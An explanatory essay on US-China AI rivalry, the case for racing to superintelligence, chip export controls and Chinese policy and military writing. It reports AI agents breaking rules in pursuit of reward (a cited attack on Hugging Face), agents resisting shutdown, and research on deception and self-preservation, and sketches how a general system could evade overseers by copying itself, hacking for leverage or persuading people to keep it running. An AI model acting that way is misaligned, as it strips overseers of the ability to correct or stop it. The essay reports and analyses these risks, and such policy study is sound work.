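# AI capabilities that promise dominance and threaten catastrophe: why rival states find them hardest to give up

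## Why some AI capabilities are hard for a state to give up

The United States and China are the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete over it for economic and military advantage. Most AI products raise familiar problems of trade and regulation. But a few capabilities, still largely undeveloped, might let one country dominate all the others, and might also cause a catastrophe that even the leading country would have no protection from. The two most important are automated AI research and superintelligence. *Automated AI research* means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems with little or no human labour. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines *superintelligence* as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

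### The basic terms

Automated research is one route to superintelligence. If AI systems become good enough engineers to help build better AI systems, those can help build better ones still. The mathematician I. J. Good called such rapid, self-reinforcing progress an *intelligence explosion*. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe several loops that could drive it: AI could improve its own algorithms, design better chips and help factories make more of them, while each advance attracts more investment. They think the early stages may already be under way, because so much AI engineering now relies on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production.

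A state that came out of this process far ahead might hold a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources great enough to let its holder "achieve complete world domination". A country that could win any war, but only by losing several of its own cities, would not meet this definition. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz observes that people who want the United States to race rarely use Bostrom's phrase and instead speak of "robust military superiority" or "decisive economic and military advantage". He argues that they mean the same thing, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

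*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it, though definitions vary slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes cases in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

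A *security dilemma*, a term from international relations, is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. Rendall and colleagues expect an intense one over superintelligence, because the mere possibility that the first state to build it could take over the world gives every other state a reason to hurry. This can happen even if no state wants world domination, and even if states are wrong about what the technology can do. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is achievable, but warn that a rival that fears the United States will gain one might attack to prevent it.

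### Two questions to put to a dangerous capability

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. They found that governments weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", meaning the injuries it inflicts, its indiscriminate effects and the disorder it threatens. Military value matters most, and successful bans mostly cover weapons that were never very effective. For example, governments agreed to prohibit weapons that leave undetectable fragments in the body, which add suffering without helping anyone win. Early in the twentieth century they also tried to limit submarine warfare and aerial bombardment, but the limits collapsed in wartime.

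Whether a state will give up a dangerous AI capability depends mainly on what it gains by holding the capability alone and on who suffers if it goes wrong. A government can tolerate a weapon that is horrible for its enemies, but it has a selfish reason for restraint when the weapon could also harm its own country.

AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons is easy for a major state to give up, because the state gains almost nothing from it. Such a state already employs trained virologists, who have little use for a system that coaches novices. Biological weapons are also poor military tools. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier objects of arms control, describes them as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. Terrorists would benefit from such AI, and a contagious pathogen can spread across borders. Hendrycks and colleagues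 conclude that all states share an interest in keeping this help from terrorists. That conclusion is sound for AI that helps amateurs. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite also worry about AI that helps a state's own scientists invent new pathogens, and there the conclusion is weaker because the state itself might see a use for it.

Offensive cyber capability is harder to renounce. An AI system that finds and exploits software flaws can help an intelligence service steal secrets and an army disable equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that cyberweapons give a state an advantage below the nuclear threshold. The harm can reach bystanders, including the attacker's own citizens, but defenders can contain some of it by repairing flaws once they know about them. Systems that are seldom updated stay exposed. A government therefore has good reason to keep the capability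 and moderate reason to fear it.

The score for cyber capability could change, however. Rendall and colleagues warn that an adversary's AI could threaten command and control, the systems through which leaders direct their forces, and a secret attack might leave one side entering a crisis unaware that its defences had already failed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as an example of a system that researchers should monitor continuously, in case it could power agents that carry out cyber operations entirely on their own. With such agents, offensive cyber capability would start to become a route to loss of control.

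Automated AI research and superintelligence score highest on both questions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of military innovation at once. Patell and Guest suggest that the sole owner of AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive work might use it to design new weapons, mount devastating cyberattacks and run finely crafted influence campaigns abroad, though they acknowledge that these are conjectures. Expert opinion lends some support to the general idea that such AI would speed up innovation. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI came to outperform humans at most tasks.

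Holding the capability also keeps it from the other side, and that may be the stronger motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose an AI race, yet they accept that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage would gravely threaten a state's security even if it never set up a worldwide tyranny. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.)

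*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence a public cost, meaning one that falls on everybody, the developer and the rival alike. Expert opinion on how likely it is varies greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities but cannot yet escape control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of warning signs such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" because too many of the experiments took place in artificial settings. This verdict grades the quality of the evidence and does not estimate probability. Three of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which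 campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the cautious verdict does not seem to reflect a sceptic's bias.

The studies cover systems only up to mid-2025, and newer events are less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems pursuing a reward will knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. The incident is far from superintelligence escaping human control, but it suggests that the problem may not be purely theoretical.

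### Why the gain and the danger rise together

States would struggle to build the useful part of superintelligence without the dangerous part, because the same properties produce both.

Speed is the clearest example of a capability that promises dominance and threatens catastrophe. A slow improvement gives a rival time to copy it, steal it or find a countermeasure, so a lasting advantage requires progress too fast for others to follow. But the developer's engineers also need time to notice and correct a system that has acquired the wrong goals. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence would come before it reached that level, and an intelligence explosion shortens that period.

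Generality similarly makes a system both more powerful and harder to control. A system that excels at weapons design, hacking, economics and persuasion might make its owner dominant, while one that can only predict how proteins fold will not. The same range of skills would give the general system many ways around its overseers. For example, Rendall and colleagues write that it could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or persuade people to leave it switched on.

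Autonomy is the subtlest of these properties. Because human labour is a bottleneck, a state gets the full benefit of AI researchers or AI commanders only when they can work without waiting for approval. Uuk and colleagues explain the risk with an argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A machine that follows orders literally is unsafe because people's instructions are incomplete, so developers give it latitude to work out what they meant. The more latitude it has, the less well they can predict and control it. Even without malice, a capable system with a badly chosen goal would also tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal.

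This link between gain and danger is a tendency, and it could break in either direction. If engineers solved the *alignment problem* (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend), a system could be both very capable and controllable. The danger would shrink while the gain remained, so states would have even less reason to hold back. The link could also break the other way, which is more worrying. Destroying is easier than ruling, and Mateusz notes that an AI system might be able to wreck or destabilise civilisation without being able to deliver a reliable victory to one side. The danger would then come before the gain, and the gain might never come.

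Automated AI research also differs from help with bioweapons or hacking because it is an input to every other capability. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and still sell it to hospitals and banks, but no similar filter can remove faster AI progress and keep its results. Better AI improves drug discovery and logistics as well as weapons. Scharre and Lamberth stress that AI, unlike landmines or missiles, has countless civilian uses. They judge a ban on all its military applications infeasible for that reason, though they think states could restrict particular uses. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares AI with nuclear weapons, which have great military value but offer weak economic incentives, whereas AI offers strong incentives of both kinds.

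A state that forgoes automated research makes slower progress in every field, which also delays civilian benefits. Its human researchers can carry on as before, but pace matters most against a rival that has not given up automated research.

### How two rivals would rank the outcomes

The table shows the dilemma for two rival states, A and B. The ranking, with 1 as the best outcome, is inferred from the gains and harms above.

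| Outcome | Rank for state A | Rank for state B |
|---|---|---|
| A holds superintelligence safely | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody builds it | 2 | 2 |
| B holds superintelligence safely | 3 | 1 |
| Someone loses control of it | 4 | 4 |

Both states rank "nobody builds it" second, so they have something to bargain over, but neither can bring it about alone. If State A holds back while B goes ahead, A gets its third or fourth choice. Holding back also does not protect A if B causes an accident, because the last row is equally bad for both states whoever causes it. Whether a state does better by racing or stopping depends on the odds and on how strongly it prefers some outcomes to others, which formal games are designed to model.

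Two parts of the ranking are debatable. Some governments might consider a rival's victory worse than a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials would accept a ten per cent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. Other governments might tolerate a rival building superintelligence safely, or even prefer that to nobody having it, if the rival were friendly enough to share the resulting medicines and economic growth. Roussel and colleagues allow for such spill-overs in their model. A state's ranking of these outcomes affects almost all of its later choices.

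Strategists and researchers have proposed four responses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay ahead of China and use part of its lead to make superintelligence safe. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence, with each state ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Roussel and colleagues argue for restraint, on the grounds that a mutual pause can serve each state's own interest. Other writers deny that AI offers such dominance. Mateusz, for example, doubts that the United States could, in any relevant period, build an AI that would let it impose its will on China without unacceptable losses.

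## The American case for getting there first

Americans who want their country to build superintelligence before China usually reason from five premises: superintelligence is near; a small lead will grow into a large one; whoever holds the large lead can dominate everyone else; an authoritarian winner would be worse than the dangers of moving fast; and a lead gives its holder time to make the technology safe. Many officials who want to "win" accept the conclusion without accepting all five premises.

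### The five premises

Companies now put dates on the first premise. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic expects "transformative" AI to arrive by 2028 and describes it as a country of geniuses in a data centre. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

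Leopold Aschenbrenner states the other four premises most fully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, AI could go from roughly human-level to far better than humans in a few months. Anthropic describes one way a lead might grow. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements to its algorithms, and this effect strengthens as AI systems take over the research.

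However, Aschenbrenner does not think the United States will keep its lead without effort. He points out that China built roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so it might build more data centres. It could also steal American algorithms, or the *weights* of a finished model (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy). A thief with a copy of an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions. The second premise therefore holds only for a country that can keep its algorithms and weights secret.

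Aschenbrenner's main example for the claim that a leader could dominate is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people while killing between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might give a country as large a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He even expects that country to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

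The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can decide a conventional war, though Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But the war provides no evidence that AI will make military research more than ten times faster, which is needed to turn a lead of one to three years into one of decades.

The fourth premise is that a dictatorship could use such power to make its rule permanent. Dictators have always needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that robots programmed for perfect obedience would remove this check. He says he prefers free societies because they can discover and correct their mistakes, not because he simply assumes American values are better.

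Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes a passage in which Amodei also warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, Amodei thinks, they could dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the reasoning incomplete. One country might have the best model while the other has better robots or more factories, so "a Chinese lead in AI" could mean anything from a higher benchmark score to a decisive military capability.

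Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Its May paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and the test measures resistance to misuse, which is weak evidence of who would lose control of a superintelligence. The hacking incidents that Amodei cites as warnings about control happened at American companies, including his own.

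The worry about obedient robots applies to any government. Aschenbrenner hopes America's constitutional tradition would restrain whoever held the power, but *China won't win the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that some people fear an authoritarian turn in the United States too. The premise is also a comparison, so it fails if racing makes loss of control likely enough.

The last premise makes the argument for speed an argument for safety as well. Aschenbrenner expects extreme risks during an intelligence explosion. He thinks the United States might need to pause for six months in the middle of one, or move a large share of its computing power to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to do either, but a two-month lead would be too short.

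He considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it. He would instead have the United States get ahead with its allies, then use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His precedent is the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons, in which America offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

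### How the argument reached government

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation published in 2026, traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. A government could want both measures for any important military technology, even if it did not expect superintelligence.

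The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and according to Transformer the ideas of imminent AGI, sudden takeoff and decisive strategic advantage then became popular in American policy circles. Policy came to centre on chips, the easiest place to slow China down.

Amodei added diplomacy to the strategy in "Machines of Loving Grace", an October 2024 essay. He proposed an "entente" of allied democracies that would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals, an idea he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. Authoritarian countries could share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Otherwise they would face militaries that AI had made superior.

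The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put it more bluntly in its 2024 report. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Manhattan Project was the American effort that built the first atomic bombs.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and more military procurement. Yet not everyone who wrote it expected superintelligence soon. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said that winning meant a world running on American technology rather than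 Chinese, a goal of market share that falls far short of the world domination Bostrom discusses.

### Three aims under one word

"Winning" can mean at least three things, and each has different consequences for restraint.

| Aim | What would satisfy it | Whether the United States could slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Winning outright | A lead large enough to dominate all rivals | Only if it still expected to win |
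| Staying ahead | A continuing margin over China | Yes, by less than the margin |
| Denying the rival | China never gains a dominant capability | Yes, provided that China slows or stops too |

The third aim is compatible with nobody building superintelligence, which was the second-best outcome for both states in the earlier ranking. Unlike a government determined to win outright, one that only wanted to deny China dominance could accept a mutual halt if it could verify it.

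American writers shift between these aims with little warning. Aschenbrenner says in a single chapter that the United States "must win", that it needs a healthy lead, and that the Chinese Communist Party must not acquire such power. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which Rendall and colleagues quote as a sign of the racing mood. Both kinds of measure can help the United States lead, but only accelerating innovation makes its own research more hurried.

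Anthropic objects to the word "race" because the word wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It wants democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it thinks safety talks with China would go best while the United States was well ahead.

### The argument in late 2026

Trump's position has changed little since his 2024 campaign. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, recalls Trump saying in a 2024 interview that AI was going to happen anyway, so America had to take the lead over China. Trump now uses the race to argue against regulation at home. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier warning that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the separate rules of 50 states.

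On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump published a series of posts, reproduced in The Western Journal's *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social* (2026). He dismissed AI taking over the world as a "HOAX" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, adding that America led China and would continue to do so. In a later post, reported in NDTV Profit's *'More Of A Hoax Than Climate Change'*, he promised that "we will be careful" but opposed restrictions that might slow "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI in general. Trump thus accepts that the lead matters but rejects Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a large one, which is to allow time to prevent an AI takeover.

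Amodei's September essay starts from the opposite judgement. Besides the faster progress, he was alarmed by the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, to check their safety practices.
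2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want training to halt, but he thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment. He still wants the United States to stay ahead. Bauschard reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wants this lead to be "as large as possible". He therefore favours tighter chip controls, action against smuggling, and measures against unauthorised *distillation*, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger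 one.

The two halves of Amodei's proposal are compatible. In his version of the argument, slowing China lets the United States be more cautious, because it can then slow its own AI development and still keep its lead.

Washington tightened that denial on 16 November, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies could not freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply such chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*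 (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Companies train leading models on much larger clusters. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on.

The rule took effect on 19 November. As the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, it also formally repealed the broader Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model weights. The Trump administration had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

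This policy is meant to preserve a lead, but it is not wholly consistent. NDTV notes that Trump has been open to selling H200 chips to China, but that Beijing held back from buying them so that it could develop its own industry. The bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as a sign that agencies disagreed about it.

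A growing lead could also worsen the security dilemma. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

### Who promoted the race

Critics argue that companies spread the story of a race because it served their interests. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors made this case in an April 2026 paper, *When the Chips Are Down*. One of the four also wrote the Transformer investigation, which draws heavily on the paper and so doesn't independently confirm it.

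Critics who say that warnings about China serve commercial interests have plenty of examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill on AI safety testing, arguing that the bill would let China take the lead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed the Pentagon to spend more to counter China and won large contracts. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

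This evidence is good reason to distrust a company's description of Chinese intentions when the company is asking for money or lighter regulation. But an interested party can still be right, so the evidence does not settle whether the five premises are true. Transformer itself grants that some advocates are "true believers" with legitimate concerns. The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic invokes China to argue for strict chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Two of the race's best-known promoters, Schmidt and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, later co-wrote the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, in which they oppose a dash for superintelligence.

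Calls to slow down face the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Both men judged Amodei by what he stood to gain, but they disagreed about where his interests lay.

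Transformer makes the more serious charge that American policymakers have mistaken a Chinese programme to use AI across the economy for a dash to AGI. If that is correct, the United States has much less reason to hurry, although by racing it could still provoke the competition it meant to win. Settling the dispute requires evidence of China's intentions, which cannot be inferred from American companies' motives.

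### Who would spend the lead

A lead makes superintelligence safer only if someone is willing to use it up by slowing down. American companies set most of the pace today, but no single company controls the lead over China. A company that is half a year ahead of its Chinese competitors may be only weeks ahead of its American ones, so if it paused alone, it would lose ground to the American companies first. Amodei's second step addresses this problem, but he acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Anthropic has promised to admit the evaluators on its own, but they could only verify that a company had slowed down, not make it do so.

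The government could order a slowdown instead, but Trump's statements suggest he wouldn't, since he treats the lead as something to keep and regulation as a threat to it. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also gives continued global dominance as the aim. A later administration might think differently, but "we will slow down if necessary" is a weak promise unless it specifies which warning signs would trigger a pause and who has the authority to order one.

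ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six or seven months behind American ones. If China carried on at full speed, Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead, and Amodei's extra year or two would exceed it.

ChinaTalk argues that China probably would not overtake America if American companies slowed down. Chinese laboratories save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that have already worked and picking up ideas from published research. The newsletter estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait longer to learn from it, and the true gap might not shrink. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside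 the companies. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would slow that growth, and ChinaTalk expects that America would then lose a good part of its lead, but not all of it.

These are rough estimates, and an error could have serious consequences. Anthropic says only that American systems are at least several months ahead and admits that such figures are uncertain. A government that followed Amodei's rule and slowed by exactly its lead would need to know how large that lead was, accounting for any progress that Chinese laboratories had kept secret. A cautious government would therefore slow by less than its full lead.

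A country that believes falling behind in AI could be permanent has a strong reason to seek a lead and will find it hard to give one up. Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty because a state with that fear would be too tempted to break it, and an American president deciding whether to pause would feel the same fear. Pausing would be easier with a large lead, since a country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be well in front. With a lead of six or seven months, the same pause would use up almost all of it, just when the country believed that every month counted.

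## What Chinese strategy writing says about advanced AI

Americans who argue for building advanced AI quickly assume that China also wants to win. If China's leaders believed that the first country with superintelligence would dominate all others, they would be unlikely to stop, and the United States would take a large risk by stopping alone. But few Chinese authors publicly argue that superintelligence would bring such dominance. Government documents mostly discuss how to spread AI through the economy and keep it under control. A prominent military article considers surprise attacks with AGI, and some company heads call superintelligence their goal, but hardly anyone connects either to lasting dominance over other countries.

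The authority of Chinese strategy writing depends on who produced it. Plans from the State Council, China's cabinet, bind ministries and provinces, which must find money and meet targets. PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), checks its articles against military and party positions, but officers can still use it to discuss ideas that nobody has adopted. Scholars advise the government, but outsiders can seldom tell whether officials take the advice. Company heads decide how to use thousands of chips, but they also want to impress investors and customers.

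The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which makes translation another difficulty. A city government that promises to support it might want AI as capable as a person, or just a chatbot that works in many kinds of business. The English translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), a PLA Daily article, thinks at least one Western analyst has confused the two meanings.

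### What the party and state want from AI

The main policy is AI Plus, a plan from August 2025 for using AI throughout the economy and society. Rong and Hu's translator reports that it aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Both targets measure use, so China could meet them with models a year behind the best American ones. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee also called for AI Plus in its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan.

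The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, held a study session on AI in April 2025. Kyle Chan, who examined China's interest in AGI for RAND in February 2026, noted that AGI did not come up at the session and rarely appears in policy documents. Its absence is evidence about China's priorities because thousands of officials learn what to work on from such documents, but it is weaker evidence about any project that only a few people would need to know about.

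However, Chinese officials also treat AI as a matter of national security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) summarises the essay, which put the security of the political regime first. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian account of a Newsweek report, lists the others as attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of sensitive data by foreign intelligence services, restrictions on technology exports, challenges to public control, and the use of AI in war. According to the same account, Chen was the first to set out publicly how falling behind in AI could endanger China's national security.

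Chen's essay shows that a very senior official fears a foreign lead. But a country can fear such a lead without believing that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. A rival with better AI could take markets or secrets from China, or defeat it in a regional war, and still be far from able to dominate it.

Chinese officials have also begun to write about loss of control. In *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, an Arabic newspaper column, Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, disputes the common Western view that China cares only about protecting the party. She describes a September report on frontier AI risks that is linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The risks it lists range from attacks on power and transport systems to catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it recommends testing systems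 before release and monitoring them afterwards. She adds that China's main standards body has published a new safety framework that addresses recent incidents, including AI agents that resisted being shut down.

In mid-November the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Still, the article makes it hard to argue that the party has never encountered the idea of an intelligence explosion. It discussed the danger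 to everyone, though, not the advantage to whoever reaches that point first.

Xi Jinping's personal views on human control are harder to establish. After Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and gives little more detail, as jacquesthibs notes. Bessent's remark therefore shows only what an American official understood Xi to accept, and it concerns military decisions, not how fast companies may develop superintelligence.

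### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

Although the government worries about control, it did not welcome Amodei's proposal for a slower pace. On 14 September, two days after he published it, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes blunter responses from state newspapers. China Daily called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook".

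Guo sounded more conciliatory a day later. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was developing at "incredible speed" and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it getting out of control. He wanted the United Nations to play the main role, and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also pointed to the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that China and the United States agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents.

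Guo's two statements are consistent if Beijing accepts that AI could escape control but distrusts the people asking it to slow down. That distrust has some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls on China. A Chinese official could fully believe his warning about rogue agents and still conclude that his solution would put most of the burden on China.

CNA reports that China regulates AI through legal duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not made a proposal like Anthropic's to place independent monitors inside companies. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but frame and rank them differently.

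State media have continued to present China's approach as the calmer one. In late November, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* contrasted AI Plus and Chinese safety rules with American arguments over whether to "arbitrarily slow" development. This is propaganda and poor evidence of what leaders say in private, but it shows that they want the public to associate China with steady adoption rather than a rush.

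### How military writers expect war to change

PLA authors often divide modern military change into stages. Mechanisation gave armies tanks and aircraft, and *informatisation* connected them through sensors and networks. In the next stage, *intelligentised warfare*, AI helps find targets, plan operations and control unmanned weapons. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the State Council's white paper of July 2019, described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Officers had taken up the subject earlier. NIDS (2022), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, cites a July 2018 PLA Daily article on meeting the challenges of intelligentised warfare.

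AI has become central to Chinese military reform, according to Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviews about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. The writers expected AI to transform four areas: battlefield awareness, command decisions, unmanned weapons, and "cognitive domain operations", which try to change what enemy soldiers and civilians believe. They also worried about bad data, malfunctions, unintended escalation and loss of human control.

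More recent military writing is mostly about putting AI into the forces China already has. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes this integration as the key to the PLA's goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed American military capabilities by the middle of the century. The RAND team analysed public statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025.

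A target that far away suggests that Chinese planners expect gradual change. If they expected superintelligence to make existing armies obsolete within a few years, they would have little reason to spend decades integrating AI with those armies. They might have set the target before they understood how quickly AI was improving, but the articles that RAND studied are recent enough to reflect a change of mind.

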